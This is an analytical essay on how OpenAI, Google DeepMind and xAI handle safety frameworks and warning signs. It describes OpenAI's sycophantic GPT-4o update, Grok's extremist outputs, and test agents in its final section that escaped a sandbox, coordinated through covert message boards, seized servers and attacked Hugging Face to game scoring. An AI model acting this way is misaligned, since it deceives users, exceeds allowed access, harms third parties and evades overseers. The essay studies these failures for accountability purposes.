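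Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Like California's response, the inquiries came after the harm, but the Commission had no power to enforce these rules when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July.

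The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc notes that some lawyers have questioned this theory. The Code commits its signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but it is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's reach.

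If the lawyers are right, the Commission could enforce the requirement to search for unlisted hazards only once a model had moved beyond research. Developers often first see unexpected behaviour earlier, during testing. If the Commission's theory prevails, a developer could be fined for failing to assess a danger missing from its own framework. This would give developers a financial reason to look beyond their lists, which SB 53 does not provide.

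## OpenAI's sycophantic model update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to win users' approval by flattering them and endorsing their errors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not name this fault, and its release tests did not measure it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to look better to the people judging them, without improving. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledges that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

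### The update and its withdrawal

The update was to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's engineers first trained it on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how these signals are weighted.

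The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

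The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many users posted screenshots of the model's replies, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

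### Good numbers and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users. In-house experts talked to the model at length in sessions they called "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old version.

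The offline results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

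The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A/B tests at OpenAI count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in such a test even if its advice has not improved. The testers were a more independent check, but they had no score to compare with the other results.

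They also had no rule to support them. OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm someone who has asked for nothing dangerous.

No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but the process did not yet include their work. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The framework did not list sycophancy as a hazard, but people at OpenAI knew about it, much as workers at Texas City had known about the hazards there.

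The testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. "Slightly off" is vague, and a sensible manager could have taken the remarks about tone as a matter of taste. But a delay would probably have done little harm, since OpenAI considered the update too subtle to announce and so had no public launch date to keep. A few more days of talking to the model might have revealed the sycophancy that users noticed over a weekend.

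### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
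- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- let volunteers try some models before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In a blog post, software developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The new tests are the best-documented result. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a model update prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI introduced one set of tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and another for conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to The Decoder, compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent on prompts related to psychosis and from 50 to 97 per cent on those related to emotional dependence. OpenAI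 built the new test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores can show improvement but not how often the models respond badly in ordinary use.

Outside evidence supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 variants of models from several developers, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. In September OpenAI released an open benchmark it had developed with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)). None of this measures sycophancy directly, since a model can respond well to a suicidal user and still praise a bad business plan.

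OpenAI has also published safety documents for smaller updates, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and one for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. This is at least partial progress on its promise to communicate.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions matters most and is the hardest to verify. Outsiders cannot tell whether testers now have more influence unless OpenAI announces, or an employee reveals, that it has held back a model for this reason. More tests would not settle the matter, because the difficulty in April 2025 was that the test results conflicted with the testers' impressions.

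### The Preparedness Framework of the same month

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout began. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four tracked categories, which are the risks that OpenAI routinely measures and prepares safeguards against. The second version rearranged them and added the research categories.

| Risk | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
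|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Tracked separately |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Research category |
| Long-range autonomy | Tracked as part of model autonomy | Research category |
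| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | No separate category | Research categories |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Dangers nobody has named | Continual search | No dedicated search |

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described the framework as covering persuasion and potential "unknown unknowns". Two months later it had removed both. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would address them through the Model Spec, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. In the same passage, OpenAI said it was still studying how models relate to people, including effects on people's emotional well-being.

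The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the April update. OpenAI had defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them, and its sample tests involved political opinions, donations and phishing emails. A sycophantic model mostly confirms what the user already believes. One sample test was closer to the April case because it involved long conversations with a digital "friend", but it measured changes of opinion on a political issue.

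Version 2 probably didn't apply to the update. It covers a smaller update only if there is a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, for example because the model has become unexpectedly more capable, and a more flattering personality is not a new capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), made the related criticism that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that have had further training), although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

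OpenAI has also changed how it adds a category. Under the Beta version, the Preparedness team watched for new kinds of risk and used monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board to argue for adding them. Other teams could also propose changes. In version 2, OpenAI says it draws on internal research and outside advice to decide what to track, and will review the framework at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group examines proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

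Sycophancy would be hard to justify as a tracked category. It is measurable, but the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence builds up over many conversations, and people can recover from it. OpenAI would also need a plausible account of how sycophancy could cause harm on the catastrophic scale the framework requires. The criteria for a research category are less demanding, but somebody would still have to propose sycophancy as one, and version 2 makes no team responsible for looking for candidates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that once had this job. OpenAI disputes this.

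Version 2 also gave lower priority to safety drills, which the Beta version had recommended holding at least once a year, partly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI preferred to keep testing its safeguards by attacking them. Such attacks are a good way to test a filter but reveal little about how managers behave when a launch is pending and the testers are uneasy.

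### Later versions, up to December 2026

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI partly restored persuasion as a risk category, for legal reasons, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes the category mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference, and doesn't mention emotional reliance or delusion. It calls its approach "exploratory" and defines risk tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It prefers to monitor for manipulation after release because it considers pre-release tests less suited to this risk.

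This preference has some merit for emotional reliance. Dependence develops over weeks of use, which a test before launch can only imitate, and OpenAI did notice the April problem through monitoring. But monitoring finds the harm only after users have been exposed to it.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had other causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) proposes to bring monitoring, alignment and security together, and does not mention user well-being. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still linking to the April 2025 framework when it placed Astra at that level on 1 September.

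OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also left the three tracked categories unchanged. OpenAI tests its models' handling of mental health separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports those tests in a chapter on health, well before the chapter on preparedness. OpenAI has thus responded to emotional reliance and delusion with product tests, without making either a category of its framework. Reaching a threshold in a tracked category can delay a release. Whether a poor result on a mental health test can do the same depends on how OpenAI keeps its promise of May 2025.

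### Whether the framework is to blame

A defender of the framework can reply that OpenAI designed it for catastrophes, and that a flattering chatbot withdrawn within days was not one. On this view, the failure was in the company's ordinary release process, and therefore in its culture. Adding every foreseeable harm to the framework would also distract people from the worst ones, which is the reason OpenAI gives for setting a high bar.

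It would be unfair to say the framework failed at its own job, but its list of tracked risks had an effect outside its scope. OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that it had reviewed general behaviour less robustly and less formally than tracked risks. Listing a risk meant that OpenAI tested for it rigorously and could stop a launch because of it. Sycophancy, which the company knew about but had not listed, had neither safeguard.

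The reply also shifts the criticism to the organisation, where it is more serious. Managers gave more weight to a number than to a warning from people they employed to notice such problems, which is calculative behaviour in Hudson's sense. But this is evidence about one product decision in 2025, and the staff who assess weapons or cyberattacks may treat a colleague's unease differently. Version 2 allows for this, since the Safety Advisory Group can consider all the available evidence and order a deeper investigation when scores are inconclusive.

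Of the four tests, OpenAI does best at looking beyond its list. It narrowly passes this test because it had researchers studying emotional reliance and experts talking to each new model without a fixed script, though neither stopped the update. It fails the test of acting before a rule required it. No rule forced OpenAI to withdraw the update, but it should have taken precautions before the launch, when the testers had doubts and it added no safeguard.

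OpenAI failed most plainly in its response to weak signals, because the decision-makers received the signal and overruled it. The company also failed to learn before being harmed. It investigated quickly and published an unusually frank account, but only after the model had reached its users. It could have written the missing test for sycophancy sooner, since the problem had already been discussed inside the company.

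## Google DeepMind and xAI: their frameworks and their conduct

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models, and Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok. The two companies have differed much more in their conduct than in their safety frameworks. METR includes both frameworks in its comparison of twelve such policies, and SaferAI scored them only four points apart. Companies with similar frameworks can therefore treat danger differently, which suggests that a threshold framework does not reveal a company's safety culture.

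### Critical capability levels and the margin below them

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, its researchers identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities the model would need to cause it. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, had seven levels, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. One described a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

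Because a model might pass a capability level between two rounds of tests, Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give notice before that happened. It aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. A result at the alert threshold, Google's name for an early-warning level, triggers a response.

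The example of Larkfield, the invented developer, shows how large the margin must be. Its capability threshold is a gain of 30 points, and its early-warning level is 15. Suppose its test can understate a model's true gain by up to 5 points, and a sixfold increase in effective compute adds 10. The early-warning level can then be no higher than 30 − 10 − 5 = 15. A model that scores 14 doesn't trigger the warning, and its true gain is at most 19. By the next round, that gain is at most 29, which is still below the threshold.

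If progress speeds up so that a sixfold increase in compute adds 18 points, the same model could reach 37 before its next test. Larkfield could lower its early-warning level to 30 − 18 − 5 = 7, or it could test at every 2.4-fold increase (roughly the square root of six). If gains rise with the logarithm of compute, testing that often halves the growth between rounds to 9 points, and a warning level of 15 is low enough again.

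Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, allows for both remedies but sets no fixed interval. Staff carry out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. The size of the margin therefore depends on how well they judge the pace of progress. They may also move an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could move the threshold every time a model reaches it.

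### What Google added and what it loosened

In February 2025 Google DeepMind added levels for models that might reason their way around human oversight. In September it added harmful manipulation, which it defines as the ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. This contrast makes Google look slightly better than it should, because the European Code of Practice also names harmful manipulation and the EU's rules had begun to apply in August. The February addition is better evidence that Google plans ahead without a legal deadline.

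Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, where a model can work out relevant details of its setting and get around basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using it internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

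Other changes gave Google more discretion. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind committed to pausing deployment or development, or adding protocols, if a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.1 sets out conditions for accepting a risk. One consideration is whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If they do, Google may judge that its own release adds little danger.

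### Late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published its first model card, a short document on the model's abilities and safety, about three weeks later. When critics complained about the delay, Google replied that the release was experimental. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, describes a general policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available.

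Google's reply explains the order of events but is a weak justification for it. A model can help an attacker just as much when its maker calls it experimental, so the documents matter from the day the public gets access. Google's staff may have finished the important tests before March despite the late publication, but nobody outside the company could check.

Google has since published more, and sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google had given its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to vetted cybersecurity defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed that month and covers tests by independent outsiders, attempts to defeat the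 safeguards, and whether the model cheats or deliberately underperforms. California law has required a summary of risk assessments at release since January 2026, so the Argon report is partly a matter of compliance. The Gemini 3 Pro report predates that requirement, but not the European rules.

### Whether AI is speeding up Google's research

Two of Google's critical levels concern AI that improves AI. A model reaches the first, acceleration, if Google or others have used it to speed up AI development, and progress is now substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second, automation, if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

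The acceleration level is unusual because staff can confirm it only after progress has sped up, whereas a biology test can measure what a model could do for an attacker who does not yet exist. Early warning therefore matters more for this level than for others. Google has the advantage of being able to examine its own research records. It reasons that no outsider is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models.

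In the October 2026 report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Six weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

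Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a great deal while progress stays on its old trend if each gain takes more work than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely, or describing models newer than Argon. But if AI now contributes more than it did in October, the safety margin may have shrunk, and the framework provides for more frequent tests in that case. A proactive laboratory would treat its chief's remark as a reason to repeat the assessment early, but Google has not announced that it will do so.

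### xAI's two numbers

xAI's early framework was visibly unfinished. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, left its thresholds as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example for a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. The finished version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, contained two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- **Restricted questions.** The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
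- **Dishonesty.** The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Google's critical capability levels describe what a model can do, and reaching one calls for safeguards, whereas xAI's numbers limit how often the finished model may misbehave. In a set of 200 restricted questions, a model passes if it answers fewer than ten, even if those are the most dangerous. A model that lies in 49 of 100 conversations in which it is pressured also passes.

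The biology number has some value because it measures whether the safeguards hold, and anyone with the test can check it. xAI also consulted outside experts to identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and built filters to block help with them. The MASK number is much harder to defend. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger it is supposed to guard against. A model that was honest in every test conversation could still take harmful actions when unsupervised.

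xAI's December 2025 framework kept both numbers and adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk (xAI, 2025). The version dated 30 June 2026 dropped both numbers, and xAI has not given a reason (xAI, 2026). The newer framework adds harmful manipulation, describes a fuller process for analysing risk and refers to risk tiers without saying what they are. An answer rate of 1 in 20 would have been among the easiest promises in the industry to enforce under SB 53.

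### Grok's failures in public

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. On 8 July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, apologised and withdrew the change. It said the change had been live for 16 hours and had made the bot echo extremist users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

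xAI released Grok 4 the next day, without a model card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It names biology as the area of highest concern, because the model's abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts. Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about half as long. The more important difference is that xAI had just seen its safeguards fail in public and went ahead on schedule.

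The framework of the same date seems odd after what happened in July. It states that xAI's models do not show high levels of concerning propensities in real-world settings, and it counts sycophancy, the fault Musk had described, among those propensities. It also presents Grok's availability on X as a way to find risks, since staff can watch the public's conversations with the model and respond quickly. Like the monitoring that caught OpenAI's sycophantic update, this method finds faults only after the public has encountered them.

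Around the turn of the year, people used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images, including fake images of real women and of minors, according to *Is safety dead at xAI* (2026). Under pressure from regulators, X limited image generation to paying users in January 2026 and then restricted the editing of photographs of real people. The first measure reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not make the tool safer. xAI's framework, last updated on 30 December, did not list this kind of abuse. That omission is defensible in a document about catastrophes, but no other part of the company's release process stopped the abuse either.

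### "Everyone's job is safety"

xAI lost much of its leadership in the following weeks. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, left in February, as Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported. Former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in a passage that Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes. Another claimed that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. These are anonymous accounts by people who had left, some of them unhappy with the company for other reasons, so they are weaker evidence than the incidents.

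Musk, xAI's owner, replied to critics in a post on X that everyone's job is safety, and that Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a safety department, according to the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange and a weak source. Mowshowitz repeated the claim in August and called it crazy, "especially if true". The remark does not appear in xAI's frameworks, which assign particular risks to "risk owners". Norman Mu, who left at about the same time, wrote in a farewell post that he had led xAI's safety team through the company's first framework, so xAI once had such a team.

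The idea fits the generative stage at the top of Hudson's ladder, where safety is part of every job and safety departments can shrink. But organisations at the bottom of the ladder may have no safety department either. The two kinds of organisation differ in whether ordinary staff stop work when they see danger, and whether managers support them. There is no public evidence that an engineer at xAI held back the July change or the image tool. The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX is also incomplete, because government agencies investigate defects in cars and license rocket launches.

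### The four tests applied

| Test | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Looked beyond its list | Partial pass: added evasion of oversight before the European rules applied | No pass on record: the hazards it added in 2026 follow the European Code |
| Acted before a rule required it | Partial pass: raised its security standard and created lower levels, but published late in 2025 | Fail: restricted image tools only under pressure from regulators |
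| Responded to weak signals | Unclear: studied automation of its research in detail, but has not publicly followed up its chief's remark | Fail: the failure in May did not prevent the one in July |
| Learned without first being harmed | Partial pass: published sooner after criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fail: changed course after public harm, twice |

Google's results are better than xAI's partly because outsiders can see less of its conduct. Grok replies to people publicly on X, where anyone can screenshot a bad answer, while most conversations with Gemini are private. There are also few accounts by Google staff of how the company handles safety concerns. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) describes burnout at Google DeepMind and the resignation of the research scientist Alex Turner, but he resigned over military contracts. The evidence places Google above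 xAI but does not establish that Google is a proactive organisation.

### Similar documents, different conduct

By summer 2026 the two frameworks were more alike than ever. In the most proactive sentence of the April version of its framework, Google DeepMind writes that "we continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" where severe harm may arise. xAI used the same words ten weeks later. Several other sentences match almost exactly, including the definition of harmful manipulation. Borrowing good practice is reasonable, and SaferAI had suggested that companies copy one another, but a company can copy a sentence about looking for new dangers without doing that work.

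xAI's document also improved while the organisation was in upheaval. SpaceX had acquired the company in February, and by March only two of the twelve founders remained, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. Musk said he was rebuilding it from the ground up. A new safety culture could in principle have grown in those months, but the framework cannot show that it did. One revision points the other way. In August 2025 xAI had named safety culture as an example of what it might examine after a serious incident. The June version keeps the clause about examining incidents and omits the example.

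If companies with similar documents behave this differently, a framework shows at most that an organisation can write one. One could reply that the documents differed when it mattered. In August 2025, Google's framework had capability levels with alert thresholds below them, while xAI's would accept a model that lied almost half the time under pressure. A careful reader could have guessed from the texts alone which company would behave worse. On this view, frameworks do reveal culture, but SaferAI's totals were too coarse to show the difference.

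The reply is partly right. A developer can write a competent framework with little effort, since there are a dozen published examples to work from, so a developer that publishes a careless one has probably not given the subject much attention. But a good framework is much weaker evidence of a good culture, because a careless developer can copy one. xAI's framework, for instance, scored higher than Google DeepMind's on both risk culture and speak-up culture. Two companies are also a small sample, and they differ in age, size and ownership as well as culture. The comparison shows that a framework's contents are not enough to establish how good a company's safety culture is, but it cannot measure how often judging a company by those contents would give the wrong answer.

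## Warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around the company's restrictions in May, June and early July. The incident therefore left an unusually detailed record of how a leading developer handles warning signs.

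The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to have no contact with each other. But they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

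### What staff knew and what they decided

The trouble began during training runs in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Some agents could not finish their tasks because they lacked access to a file they needed. On 12 May, one of them left a note on a server asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

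| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Decision open to them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whether to stop the runs or alert the staff who handle incidents | The message board stayed in use, and the leaders who handled July's outage did not know about it |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found its agents using the message board | Whether to stop the test | They advised that stopping it was not required |
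| 4–6 July | The server failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | How much to find out before reopening it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter access |
| 7 July | Incident leaders knew of a security breach but not of the message board's existence or importance | Whether to resume cybersecurity tests | OpenAI resumed them |
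| 11–13 July | Apparently nothing, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | None that staff were aware of | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Whether to check OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19–21 July | An alert revealed unusual account activity, and evidence then linked it to Hugging Face | Whether to stop the tests, and whom to tell | OpenAI stopped them, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

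A note asking for a missing file looks trivial, and a large developer must see many oddities in training. Forbidden internet access is more serious. The team in May saw a restriction fail, which is much more definite evidence of a problem than the feeling among ChatGPT's testers in 2025 that a model was slightly off. OpenAI has not explained what the team did about it. The team may have told nobody, or it may have told somebody who did nothing, and these would be different failures of safety culture.

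The delay probably also made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together. The research agents that set up a second message board in July had been in training while the first was open, and OpenAI thinks this made them more likely to come up with the idea.

On 27 June the responders investigated the alert and correctly traced it to the test. OpenAI doesn't say why they let the test run. They may have found the source reassuring, because a test in which agents attack software will naturally set off security alarms. But agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept it for another week.

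OpenAI responded quickly on 5 and 6 July, and its response would have been sensible for an ordinary break-in. It closed the flaw it had found and reported it to the company that makes the server software. But it resumed testing without establishing why agents with separate tasks had been cooperating. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not. Hudson described a similar delay in calculative organisations. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

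A division of labour may have contributed. Security staff are good at fixing vulnerabilities, but someone else has to ask why a model was looking for one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even after the attack, the company first understood it mainly as a security issue and only later recognised that the models had turned to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

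OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July shows that its staff did not suspect their own agents. Hugging Face had already said that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible for the intrusion, although it did not know which model powered the system (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had found agents in control of one of its own servers less than two weeks earlier. It linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after a separate alert. By then the intrusion was over, but agents had gone on to gain administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

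### The scale of the attack and the investigators' remit

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the second message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also reached four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

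The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they needed to review about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that the model made errors they did not catch for some time, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

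The investigators' narrow remit is the main limitation for a study of safety culture. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test. The questions did not cover the events in training in May or OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned reforms. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. The damaging parts are probably true, since a company has little reason to invent a decision that makes it look bad, but outsiders can't tell what OpenAI left out.

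### What the framework required during testing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered danger before release, but it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. The research model was not intended for release, so a High rating would probably not have obliged the people running the test to do anything.

OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, a level it first assigned to Astra in September. The research model arguably belonged there too, because its agents found unknown flaws and used them to break into a well-protected company without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has not said so. Even if it had been willing to apply the label, it would first have needed evidence, which it gathered through tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI could therefore have tested a model with Critical capabilities before anyone knew that the model needed the safeguards for that level.

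The framework named undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy as research categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI also listed loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, so it had named the danger in the month its staff first saw the message board. But the staff who responded on 27 June seem to have had no clear rule about which agent behaviour should stop a test, since OpenAI began developing such rules only after the attack.

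An outside warning came 18 months before the incident. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) said that models could misbehave during training or internal use, and that testing before release does nothing to catch this. METR was thinking of agents that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, and it did not predict that an agent would attack a third party during a safety test. Still, a developer looking beyond its own list of risks could have asked what an agent might do while staff were testing it.

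### Why a safety test caused harm

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, and let some agents work far longer than its products allow. These choices make sense for measurement, but they remove protections. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce attacks on infrastructure during this test by more than a hundredfold.

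Cybersecurity tests also resemble the harmful activity they measure more closely than most biology tests do. Larkfield's volunteers only planned work with harmless microbes, so even a perfect score caused no harm. An agent taking ExploitGym breaks into software, and the test differs from an attack only in the choice of target. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to control that choice.

Impossible tasks made the agents more likely to leave the sandbox. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 were about 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could cheat.

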